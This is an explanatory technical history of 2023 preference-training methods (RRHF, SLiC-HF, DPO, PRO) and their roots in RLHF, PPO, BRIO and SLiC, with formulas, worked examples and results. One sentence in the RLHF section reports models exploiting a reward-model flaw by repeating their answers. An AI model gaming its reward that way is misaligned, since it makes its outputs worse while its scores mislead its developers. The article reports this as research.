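# RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO: four ways to train on preferences without reinforcement learning, April to June 2023

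## Background: training on human preferences in early 2023

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A chatbot is a language model trained further to give good answers. Much of that further training uses human preferences, collected by having people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In early 2023, the standard way to use these comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

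Between 11 April and 30 June 2023, four research groups published methods for training language models on preference comparisons without reinforcement learning: RRHF (Alibaba and Tsinghua University), SLiC-HF (Google), DPO (Stanford) and PRO (Peking University and Alibaba). Each uses an ordinary supervised loss, a measure of error on given examples that training reduces step by step. This is possible because a language model already assigns a probability to any answer.

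### How a language model scores a response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate a response, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To score an existing response, the program feeds in the whole response and looks up the probability of each of its tokens.

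Suppose the prompt asks how to whiten a shirt, and the response has three tokens: "Try", "baking", "soda". Say the model gives "Try" a probability of 0.2, "baking" 0.1 once "Try" is in place, and "soda" 0.9 after "Try baking". The probability of the whole response is the product, 0.018. For long responses such products become too small to handle, so programmers add logarithms: −1.61 − 2.30 − 0.11 = −4.02. This sum is the sequence log-likelihood. With x for the prompt, y for the response, y_t for its t-th token and π for the model, it reads

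$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If "Try strong acid" has token probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.3, its log-likelihood is −7.42, and the model ranks it below baking soda.

Length distorts the comparison, because nearly every extra token adds a negative number. A six-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.4 totals −5.50, which is lower than the other response's −4.02 even though its typical token is more probable. Dividing each total by the number of tokens, called length normalization, gives −0.92 and −1.34, which reverses the order. Some of the four methods do this and others don't.

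Scoring text this way was routine before 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) tested its models on multiple-choice questions by taking the option with the highest likelihood, in most cases after dividing the likelihood by the option's length in characters. But a high likelihood only means that the model is likely to write the text. Nothing in ordinary pretraining makes a ranking by likelihood agree with what people prefer. RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO all aim to make the two agree.

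### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI developed the procedure on summarization and then applied it to general instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out most of the details. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the second system, InstructGPT.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to raise the log-likelihood of those answers. SFT is simple and stable, but it cannot use bad answers. It also treats all departures from the demonstration alike. Stiennon and colleagues point out that maximizing likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym.

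The reward model comes next. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. OpenAI then took an SFT model, removed its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

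$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l the other one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the labeler actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

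If the preferred response scores one point higher, the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes neither the predicted chance nor the loss, so the absolute level of the reward has no meaning (OpenAI shifted it so that the demonstrations averaged zero). DPO's derivation depends on this property.

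A single reward scale is a strong assumption, but it held up tolerably in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared the choices its reward models predicted with the choices people made. The models were very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone and slightly underconfident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

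In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, trains against the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in the form that most of the later literature uses:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

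The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy π_θ generates. The second is the KL penalty, which increases as the policy moves away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If "Try baking soda" has a log-likelihood of −4.02 under the reference model and −2.02 under the policy, the difference is 2, and with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.2 points from that response's reward.

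The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it has seen. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It is not always enough. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on questions from StackExchange, and several of the models learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model by repeating their own answers.

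Reinforcement learning is used because the policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through the sampling step. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works by trial and error instead. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the reference model supplies the log-likelihoods for the penalty. A fourth network, the value model, estimates the remaining reward at each token, and these estimates are used to identify tokens that led to a better result than expected. The update makes those tokens more probable. PPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, so raising the probability beyond a set limit (commonly 20%) doesn't improve the training objective further. The policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

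RLHF improved results enough to justify its difficulty. Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size.

### Why PPO was awkward outside the large laboratories

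The most obvious obstacle was memory. PPO uses four models throughout training. It trains the policy and the value model, and keeps the reward model and the reference model fixed. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) put the memory needed for the weights at four times the size of the policy, compared with one times for a method that trains only the policy. Their figure assumes four networks of equal size, as in OpenAI's summarization work. InstructGPT used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters for a policy of up to 175 billion, so the multiple can be much lower. PPO's memory use was still prohibitive for the models that universities could handle. Santacroce and colleagues, at Microsoft, estimated that PPO on every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA would take 220 gigabytes, when a top graphics processor held 80, and did not run it, citing the extreme cost.

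PPO was also slow. In the same Microsoft experiments, a variant of PPO that uses less memory, training small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the original weights, fitted into 68 gigabytes. It took 18.75 seconds per example, 17.23 to run the models and 1.52 to update them. PPO samples responses during training, so each batch has to wait for the previous update. Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI's summarization run used about a million sampled responses in batches of 512, which makes roughly 2,000 sequential rounds of sampling and updating. A method that samples everything from the starting model can generate all its responses in parallel before training begins.

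PPO was also hard to tune. It requires choosing the weight of the KL penalty, the clipping range, a way to normalize the rewards, and a starting point for the value model, as well as the usual learning rates and batch sizes. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a July report from Fudan University and ByteDance, describe repeated failed runs and a trial-and-error cost that kept researchers from attempting the RLHF stage. An open library called trlX already existed by April, and Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, took most of their PPO settings from it, so Zheng, Dou and colleagues overstate the case when they also blame an absence of open-source implementations. Even with working code, the method was not easy. As late as March 2024, it took a full paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), to document how to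 reproduce OpenAI's summarization result.

Most of these complaints come from people proposing an alternative, which is a reason for some skepticism. PPO does require extra networks and sampling during training, whoever runs it. The complaint about instability is weaker, because instability depends on the team's skill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both made PPO work.

### Open models and public preference data

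The sudden supply of models to train turned an inconvenience into a pressing problem. In late February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to researchers in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor.

Two weeks later, on 13 March, a Stanford group released the recipe for a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 demonstrations for under $500, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89, but five of the authors were the judges, so the near tie is weak evidence of equal quality. Any university group with eight good processors could now do the first stage of RLHF, supervised fine-tuning, in an afternoon. The third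 stage, reinforcement learning, was still as hard as before.

Preference data was also free to download, in two collections that run through the rest of this history:

- **Helpful and Harmless**, from Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and at each turn saw two possible replies. In one set of conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply; in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one, which marks the other reply as preferable. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 for harmlessness. The labels are noisy: Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.
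- **Reddit TL;DR**, from OpenAI. The prompts are Reddit posts, and the responses are short summaries from various models or from the posts' own authors. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI trained and monitored its labelers closely, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

RRHF and PRO used the Anthropic dialogues, SLiC-HF used the Reddit summaries, and DPO used both. Researchers still work with these datasets. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the dialogues, and *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses the summaries.

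Neither collection fits PPO directly. PPO is a form of online training, which means that it learns from responses sampled from the model as it changes, whereas the public comparisons concern responses that other models wrote months or years earlier. In RLHF the reward model bridges the gap, by carrying the old judgments over to new text. Offline training, on responses fixed in advance, could use the pairs as they stand. The risk is that they may look little like anything the model in training would write. (The words have other uses in the older papers. Bai and colleagues call their training "online" when they collect fresh human comparisons and retrain every week or so, and Stiennon and colleagues call theirs "offline" because labelers received comparisons in large batches.)

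Descriptions of the new methods often say that they work "without a reward model", and the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that nobody trains a reward model at all, and the human labels go straight into the loss. It can also mean that there is none inside the training loop: a reward model scores or ranks the responses beforehand, and only the language model stays in memory once training starts. Both arrangements occur among the four papers, whose first versions appeared within 80 days:

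- **11 April 2023:** RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback"), by Yuan and colleagues.
- **17 May 2023:** SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), by Zhao and colleagues.
- **29 May 2023:** DPO (direct preference optimization), by Rafailov and colleagues.
- **30 June 2023:** PRO (preference ranking optimization), by Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*.

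## Before 2023: ranking losses in translation and summarization

Machine translation researchers were training systems to rank their own outputs more than a decade before RRHF. A translation system of around 2010 generated many candidate translations of a sentence and described each with numbers called features, such as the lengths of its phrases or its score under a language model. It multiplied each feature by a weight, added the results and output the candidate with the highest total. Engineers called the search for good weights tuning.

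The usual tuning method, MERT (minimum error rate training), considered only the candidate that came out on top, and it could not handle more than a couple of dozen features. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, trained on pairs of candidates instead. An automatic measure decided which of two translations was better, and training adjusted the weights until the better one had the higher total. The measure was a variant of BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with human reference translations. Since the total is a weighted sum, candidate a beats candidate b exactly when the weights give a positive total to the difference between their features:

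$$w \cdot x_a > w \cdot x_b \iff w \cdot (x_a - x_b) > 0.$$

Tuning thus becomes a matter of sorting difference vectors into positive and negative ones, and free software for that task already existed.

Hopkins and May illustrate this with the French sentence "il ne va pas" and two features. "He does not go" has features (3, 8) and quality 0.42, and "she not go" has features (6, 1) and quality 0.12. Subtracting the second's features from the first's gives (−3, 7). Weights of (−2, 1) give this difference a positive total, 13, so they rank the pair correctly. For "je ne vais pas", the same weights put "I go not" above "we do not go", although the second has slightly higher measured quality, 0.18 against 0.15. Training would have ignored that mistake because the gap is so small. Hopkins and May drew 5,000 pairs per sentence, discarded any whose quality differed by less than 0.05, and kept the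 50 with the largest differences, because they wanted to separate good translations from bad ones, not to order near ties.

Across twelve combinations of language pair, translation system and feature set, the method did about as well as the best alternatives or better. It also worked with thousands of features, where MERT failed completely. Hopkins and May called it pairwise ranking optimization, or PRO, but it is a different method from the 2023 PRO.

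### Why a probable output may be a bad one

Neural networks later replaced these systems and their handful of weights. Developers trained neural translators and summarizers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written examples. These models rank their candidates by sequence log-likelihood, but the rankings turned out to be poor.

Summarization researchers could measure a summary's quality with ROUGE, which scores its overlap with a human-written reference from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested BART, a model of about 400 million parameters, on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. BART generated candidate summaries for each article. The best and worst by ROUGE differed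 by about 20 ROUGE-1 points on average, yet BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The same fault appeared in beam search, which looks for high-probability text by keeping several partial outputs at each step and extending the most probable ones. When Liu and colleagues widened BART's search from 4 partial outputs to 100, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.29 to 42.79, although a wider search ought to help.

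The cause is the training data, which usually has one reference summary per article. A model that fit this data perfectly would give the reference a probability of one and every other summary zero, so the training objective doesn't rank imperfect summaries against each other. But when a model summarizes a new article, it has only imperfect summaries to choose from. Developers had long worked around the problem at generation time by normalizing for length or forbidding repeated phrases.

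Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training instead, to deal with one symptom. Language models tend to get stuck in loops. When Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and always took its most probable next token, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.6% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token c is

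$$-\log\big(1 - \pi(c \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

The penalty for a token is 0.69 when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. One version of the method penalizes words that have already occurred in the passage. Another has the model write a continuation of 100 tokens and penalizes the tokens in any word sequence it repeats. Using both versions together cut repeats under beam search from 52% to 1.3%, and crowdworkers found the new model's text more natural than the old model's in 82% of comparisons. The model's ability to predict real Wikipedia text hardly changed, so the usual test of a language model would not have shown the improvement.

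Unlike SFT, unlikelihood training can lower the probability of bad text, including text the model itself has written. But it identifies bad text by a fixed rule about repetition, not by comparing one whole output with another.

*SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) compared whole outputs using a second network. BART first wrote 16 candidate summaries of an article, using a form of beam search that forces the candidates to differ. The second network, RoBERTa, then turned the article and each candidate into vectors, and the candidate whose vector was most similar to the article's became the output. Liu and Liu trained RoBERTa to rank the candidates in the order of their ROUGE scores without using the reference summary, since new articles have none.

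This raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.39 to 46.67. Always choosing the best of the 16 candidates would have given 54.36, while choosing at random would have given 43.98, slightly below BART's normal output. So BART could already write much better summaries than it usually produced, but its likelihoods did little to identify them. On XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the gain was only half a point. Liu and Liu suggest that such short summaries leave less room for the candidates to differ.

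### BRIO and the margin ranking loss

SimCLS needs two networks to write a summary, one to generate candidates and one to score them. In BRIO, Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu, Dragomir Radev and Graham Neubig removed the scoring network by using the generator's own likelihood as the score. BRIO trains BART to assign higher likelihoods to better candidates.

Both systems use a margin ranking loss, also called a hinge loss. If s₊ is the score of the better output, s₋ the score of the worse one and m a chosen margin, the loss is

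$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s_+ - s_-)\big).$$

The margin loss is zero when the better output's score exceeds the worse one's by at least m. Otherwise, it equals m minus the difference between the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when they are already in the right order.

BRIO's score for a summary S of a document D is the sequence log-likelihood divided by a power of the summary's length |S|:

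$$f(S) = \frac{\log \pi(S \mid D)}{|S|^{\alpha}}.$$

With α = 1 this is ordinary length normalization. The candidates S₁, S₂ and so on run from the highest ROUGE score to the lowest, and the loss adds up all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big).$$

The margin grows with the gap in rank. Adjacent candidates need scores only λ apart, while the best of 16 must score 15λ above the worst. SimCLS used the same rule, which Liu and Liu took from earlier work on extracting sentences.

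Take three invented candidates, with α = 1 and λ = 0.1:

| Candidate | Rank by ROUGE | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | −16.0 | −0.80 |
| B | 2 | 12 | −9.0 | −0.75 |
| C | 3 | 10 | −9.0 | −0.90 |

- **A and B.** A should lead by 0.1 but trails by 0.05, so the loss is 0.15.
- **A and C.** A is two ranks higher and should lead by 0.2. It leads by 0.1, so the loss is 0.10 even though the order is right.
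- **B and C.** B should lead by 0.1 and leads by 0.15, so the loss is zero.

The total is 0.25. The next training step raises A's score and lowers those of B and C, with twice the weight on A because A appears in both nonzero terms. Without length normalization, A would trail each of the others by 7 points.

The ranking loss works on whole summaries, and Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on it alone could still rank summaries but could no longer write them. They therefore added the SFT loss on the reference summary, which is a cross-entropy loss:

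$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}.$$

The best weight γ on CNN/DailyMail was 100. With γ = 1, ROUGE-1 was 46.01; with 100 it was 47.78, and with 1,000 it dropped to 46.83. (The settings there look odd next to the example. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, which makes the scores very small, and their search for a good margin settled on λ = 0.001.)

BRIO set new records on both main datasets. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, where the starting model was PEGASUS, it rose from 47.46 to 49.07. The model now ranked the better of the two extreme candidates first 79.6% of the time, up from 54.8%. Widening the beam search to 100 now improved ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail slightly, to 48.23. Across all 16 of a model's own candidates, the correlation between the ranking by likelihood and the ranking by ROUGE rose from 0.05 to 0.18 but remained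 weak.

Unlike SFT, a ranking loss can suppress flaws that a model picks up from its reference summaries. Some CNN/DailyMail references contain the words "click here", left over from web links. BART learned to reproduce the phrase and did so in 96 of its test summaries. BRIO never produced it, probably because candidates containing it rarely scored well on ROUGE, so training lowered their probability.

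Liu and colleagues trained BRIO to match ROUGE's order and then evaluated it with ROUGE, so it might have learned to exploit the measure. To check, they scored the summaries with BERTScore, which compares meanings through a neural network's representations, and BRIO improved on that too. The loss does not depend on ROUGE in particular, and they also trained a version on BERTScore's ordering. Its ROUGE-1 score was almost as high, at 47.53. BRIO is still used as an ordinary summarizer. *Can summarization approximate simplification?* (2025), for example, used it to shorten news articles.

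### SLiC: calibration as a third stage of training

In October 2022, a Google team proposed a similar method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), as a general stage of training after pretraining and fine-tuning (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*). Yao Zhao is also first author on SLiC-HF.

SLiC starts with a fine-tuned model, which generates 15 candidates for each input in its training set. This happens once, before calibration starts, so SLiC trains offline. The candidates came mainly from beam search, but random sampling from the more probable tokens worked almost as well.

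SLiC ranks the candidates by their similarity to the reference text, using the vectors with which the model represents each token in context. It matches spans of one, two, four and eight tokens in the candidate with the closest spans in the reference, and combines the similarities into one number, s. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure to avoid training on the metric they would report. Ranking by ROUGE gave nearly the same improvement, 3.26% compared with 3.20% for the internal measure.

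They then compared four calibration losses. In the table, ℓ is a candidate's sequence log-likelihood (without length normalization), p its probability and β a constant. A plus sign marks the candidate more similar to the reference, and a minus sign marks the less similar one. Numbered candidates are ordered from most to least similar. The gain is the relative improvement in average ROUGE over the fine-tuned model, for a 500-million-parameter model on four summarization datasets.

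| Loss | Formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | $\max(0,\ \beta - \ell_+ + \ell_-)$ | 4.27% |
| Margin | $\max(0,\ \beta(s_+ - s_-) - \ell_+ + \ell_-)$ | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | $\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\ \beta(j-i) - \ell_i + \ell_j)$ | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | $-\sum_i s_i\, p_i / \sum_k p_k$ | 3.47% |

The rank loss is the margin ranking loss on one pair, with the same margin for every pair. The margin loss requires a larger margin when the gap between the two candidates' similarity scores is larger. The list-wise loss is BRIO's without length normalization. The expected reward loss has no margin and shifts probability towards candidates with high similarity. The rank loss, the simplest of the four, did best, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact similarity scores. That conclusion is tentative, because the differences are less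 than a percentage point. The rank loss also has a practical advantage, because it needs only two candidates in memory at a time.

SLiC adds a second term to keep the model close to its fine-tuned state, and Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. One is the cross-entropy loss on the reference text, as in BRIO. The other is a KL term that compares the model's token probabilities with those of the frozen fine-tuned model. It resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but SLiC computes it on the reference text instead of the model's own responses. The two versions performed about equally, with gains of 4.06% and 4.09%. Without either term, the gain was still 3.48%. This is surprising because in BRIO, training on the ranking loss alone ruined the model's ability to generate text. The two methods use different scores and margins, and either difference might explain the result.

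Calibration also made the old workarounds unnecessary. Turning off length normalization in beam search lowered the fine-tuned model's average ROUGE score by 5% and the calibrated model's by about 0.1%. On a dataset of Reddit stories, calibration reduced the share of summaries with immediately repeated phrases from 0.90% to 0.12%, although the loss has no term for repetition.

For the final test, Zhao and colleagues calibrated a 2-billion-parameter PEGASUS model on eight tasks. They scored the two question tasks with ROUGE-L and the other six with ROUGE-2.

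| Task | Fine-tuned | Calibrated | Previous best (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, news summaries | 21.91 | 24.18 | 23.55 (340 million, BRIO) |
| XSum, one-sentence news summaries | 26.77 | 27.09 | 27.1 (268 billion) |
| RedditTIFU, story summaries | 10.12 | 11.13 | 10.98 (340 million) |
| SAMSum, chat summaries | 29.21 | 29.88 | 29.60 (20 billion) |
| SQuAD, writing questions | 52.59 | 53.28 | 52.13 (110 million) |
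| MS MARCO, answering questions | 70.73 | 71.06 | 69.77 (unknown) |
| WebNLG, describing data | 52.97 | 55.52 | 55.40 (20 billion) |
| CommonGen, sentences from given concepts | 36.17 | 38.49 | 37.40 (20 billion) |

Calibration improved scores on every task, by a third of a point to more than two points. Part of the improvement may come from a wider beam search, since the calibrated models kept ten partial outputs, compared with five for the fine-tuned models. The lead over BRIO is also less impressive than the scores alone suggest, because BRIO came within a point using a model less than a quarter of the size.

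The benefit of calibration did not shrink as models grew from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. On CNN/DailyMail, a calibrated 50-million-parameter model reached a ROUGE-1 score of 45.15, almost matching the 45.29 of a fine-tuned model forty times larger. On XSum, the small model was far behind, scoring 43.01 to the larger model's 48.91. CNN/DailyMail summaries mostly copy sentences from the article, so choosing well among candidates may matter more there than writing ability.

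### From reference texts to human preferences

BRIO and SLiC both rewarded similarity to a reference text, which makes sense only if the references are good and similarity tracks quality. By late 2022 there was strong evidence against both assumptions. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), people compared summaries of 200 recent news articles written by BRIO, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and a third model. They overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's. On standard datasets, however, GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points below the best fine-tuned models, which researchers would normally have taken as a clear sign of worse summaries. The comparison was somewhat unfair to BRIO, because its XSum version had learned from articles with the first sentence removed and wrote very poor summaries for about 30% of the BBC articles until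 the researchers intervened. Even so, a ranking loss based on ROUGE would often have lowered the probability of the summaries that people liked best.

A margin ranking loss requires only a label for which of two outputs is better, so the same loss works whether that label comes from ROUGE or from a person. Liu and Liu noted in 2021 that their ranking could be based on "any automated evaluation metrics or human judgments", but they used ROUGE. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues counted the absence of human feedback as an advantage of SLiC.

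One reason to avoid human feedback was cost. CNN/DailyMail has 287,000 training articles, and 16 candidates for each make about 4.6 million summaries. ROUGE can score them all automatically, but nobody could afford to pay people to read them. The public preference pairs, or a reward model trained on them, could take the place of those readers. A 2024 survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, describes the reward model as a replacement for SLiC's similarity function. Zhao and colleagues argue in SLiC-HF that a measure of similarity to a reference cannot show when an output is better than the reference. Human preferences remove that limit. In the spring of 2023, RRHF and SLiC-HF both replaced similarity to a reference with rankings from people or a reward model, which turned a method for imitating reference summaries more closely into a method of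 preference training.

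## 11 April 2023: RRHF ranks responses by their probability

RRHF follows BRIO but uses a reward model's ranking instead of ROUGE's. The paper's title originally ended in "without tears", but Yuan and colleagues dropped the phrase from the version they published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2023. Some figures differ slightly between the April version and the October revision. The figures below are from October unless noted.

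### The method

RRHF needs several responses to each prompt, which can come from the model itself, another model such as ChatGPT, or a person. A reward model or a human judge gives each response y_i a score r_i. The responses can be collected and scored before training. During training, the language model computes its own score p_i for each response, which is the length-normalized sequence log-likelihood, the same as BRIO's score with α = 1.

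The ranking loss then adds up every pair that the language model puts in the wrong order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j).$$

The rewards determine only which response in a pair should come first. Their sizes have no effect on the loss.

For the question about whitening a shirt, the average log-probability per token was −1.34 for "Try baking soda", −2.47 for "Try strong acid" and −0.92 for the six-token response. If the reward model ranks baking soda first, the six-token response second and acid last, only baking soda and the six-token response are in the wrong order, and the ranking loss is −0.92 − (−1.34) = 0.42. This loss pushes the probability of the baking soda response up and that of the six-token response down. It has no effect on the acid response, which is already last.

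BRIO also required a margin between the scores that grew with the gap in rank. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin for simplicity, because their results were good without it. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but a model could then bring the ranking loss to zero by giving every response the same score.

The second term in the loss works against that outcome. It is the ordinary SFT loss on the response with the highest reward:

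$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{best}}).$$

RRHF's SFT term uses the top-ranked response, whether a person or a model wrote it, whereas BRIO's used the human reference summary. RRHF gives the SFT and ranking losses equal weight, while BRIO worked best with a weight of 100 on the ranking loss.

RRHF has no KL penalty. A penalty would require keeping a reference model in memory and tuning a coefficient, and RRHF was designed to avoid both. Omitting it is also less risky than in PPO, which keeps sampling new text and so can train the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. With a fixed set of responses, training can only make the model favour some of those already in the set.

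RRHF needs one or two models during training where PPO normally uses four, but it saves less memory than that difference suggests because it has to process several responses to a prompt together. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt therefore takes more GPU memory than in PPO.

### Results on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues

The main experiments started from the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Alpaca and used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. For each prompt, the candidates were several replies generated by the starting model and the two replies in the dataset. A public reward model, built on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, ranked them. On held-out pairs, its ranking matched people's preference 68.5% of the time.

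The same reward model also scored the finished systems, so the main results are the scores it gave each method's responses. These scores only roughly approximate human opinion.

Untuned Alpaca had a mean reward of −1.18, and PPO raised it to −1.03. RRHF also reached −1.03 (−1.02 in one table of the October version) when the training replies came from diverse beam search, which forces the replies to differ. A second round of training, with new replies from the tuned model, brought RRHF to −0.96.

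These differences are small. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, a lead of 0.15 points corresponds to a predicted chance of about 54% that people would prefer the tuned model's reply. RRHF matched PPO in this experiment, but PPO had not improved Alpaca by much.

Human judges also rated the two methods about equally. In 100 comparisons, they preferred RRHF's reply 27 times and PPO's 25 times, and rated the other 48 as ties. Pairs of judges gave the same label to 57.7% of a shared set of examples and directly contradicted each other on about 16%. With only 52 decisive judgments, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

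A different test shows more clearly what the ranking loss changed. Yuan and colleagues took pairs of replies from the dataset and checked whether each model gave the human-preferred one the higher average log-probability:

| Model | Agreement with human choice |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.1% |
| Alpaca | 45.1% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.0% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.8% |
| The GPT-J reward model | 68.5% |

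Before training, the model's likelihoods were slightly worse than chance at identifying the preferred reply. RRHF raised their accuracy most of the way to that of the reward model it learned from, so an RRHF model can serve as a rough reward model as well as a chatbot. PPO barely changed the accuracy, although it earned about the same reward as RRHF. That makes sense, because PPO adjusts the probabilities of the model's own samples and never trains on the dataset's replies.

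The ranking loss also improved what the model wrote. Trained on replies from ordinary beam search and the dataset, the model scored −1.03 with the full method and −1.14 without the ranking loss, which left only SFT on the best reply. Untuned Alpaca scored −1.18, so SFT on the best reply accounts for 0.04 points of the improvement and the ranking loss for 0.11. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that the worse replies carried useful information.

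### Learning from the best of n

The quality of the responses mattered more than the choice of starting model. When Yuan and colleagues trained on the dataset's two responses alone, LLaMA, Alpaca and a version of Alpaca with an extra round of SFT all scored −1.31. When each model generated its own responses through diverse beam search, LLaMA scored −1.34, Alpaca −1.02 and the Alpaca with extra SFT −1.19. LLaMA did worst because it had never learned to follow instructions, so the responses it generated for training were poor.

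The result of −1.31 is lower than the −1.18 that Alpaca scored without preference training. Training on human preference data had made the model worse, at least as measured by the reward model, because Alpaca's replies were already better than those in the dataset. Even the better reply in each pair averaged −1.28.

A comparison of the training responses with the finished models reveals a pattern. All the runs below started from Alpaca:

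| Responses used for training | Mean reward | Mean reward of the best response per prompt | Reward after RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's two replies only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's replies only (diverse beam search) | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca's replies (beam search) and the dataset's | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca's replies (diverse beam search) and the dataset's | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
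| Second round, with replies from the tuned model | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first four rows, the trained model's reward is within 0.07 points of the average for the best available response. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_i r(x,y_i)\Big].$$

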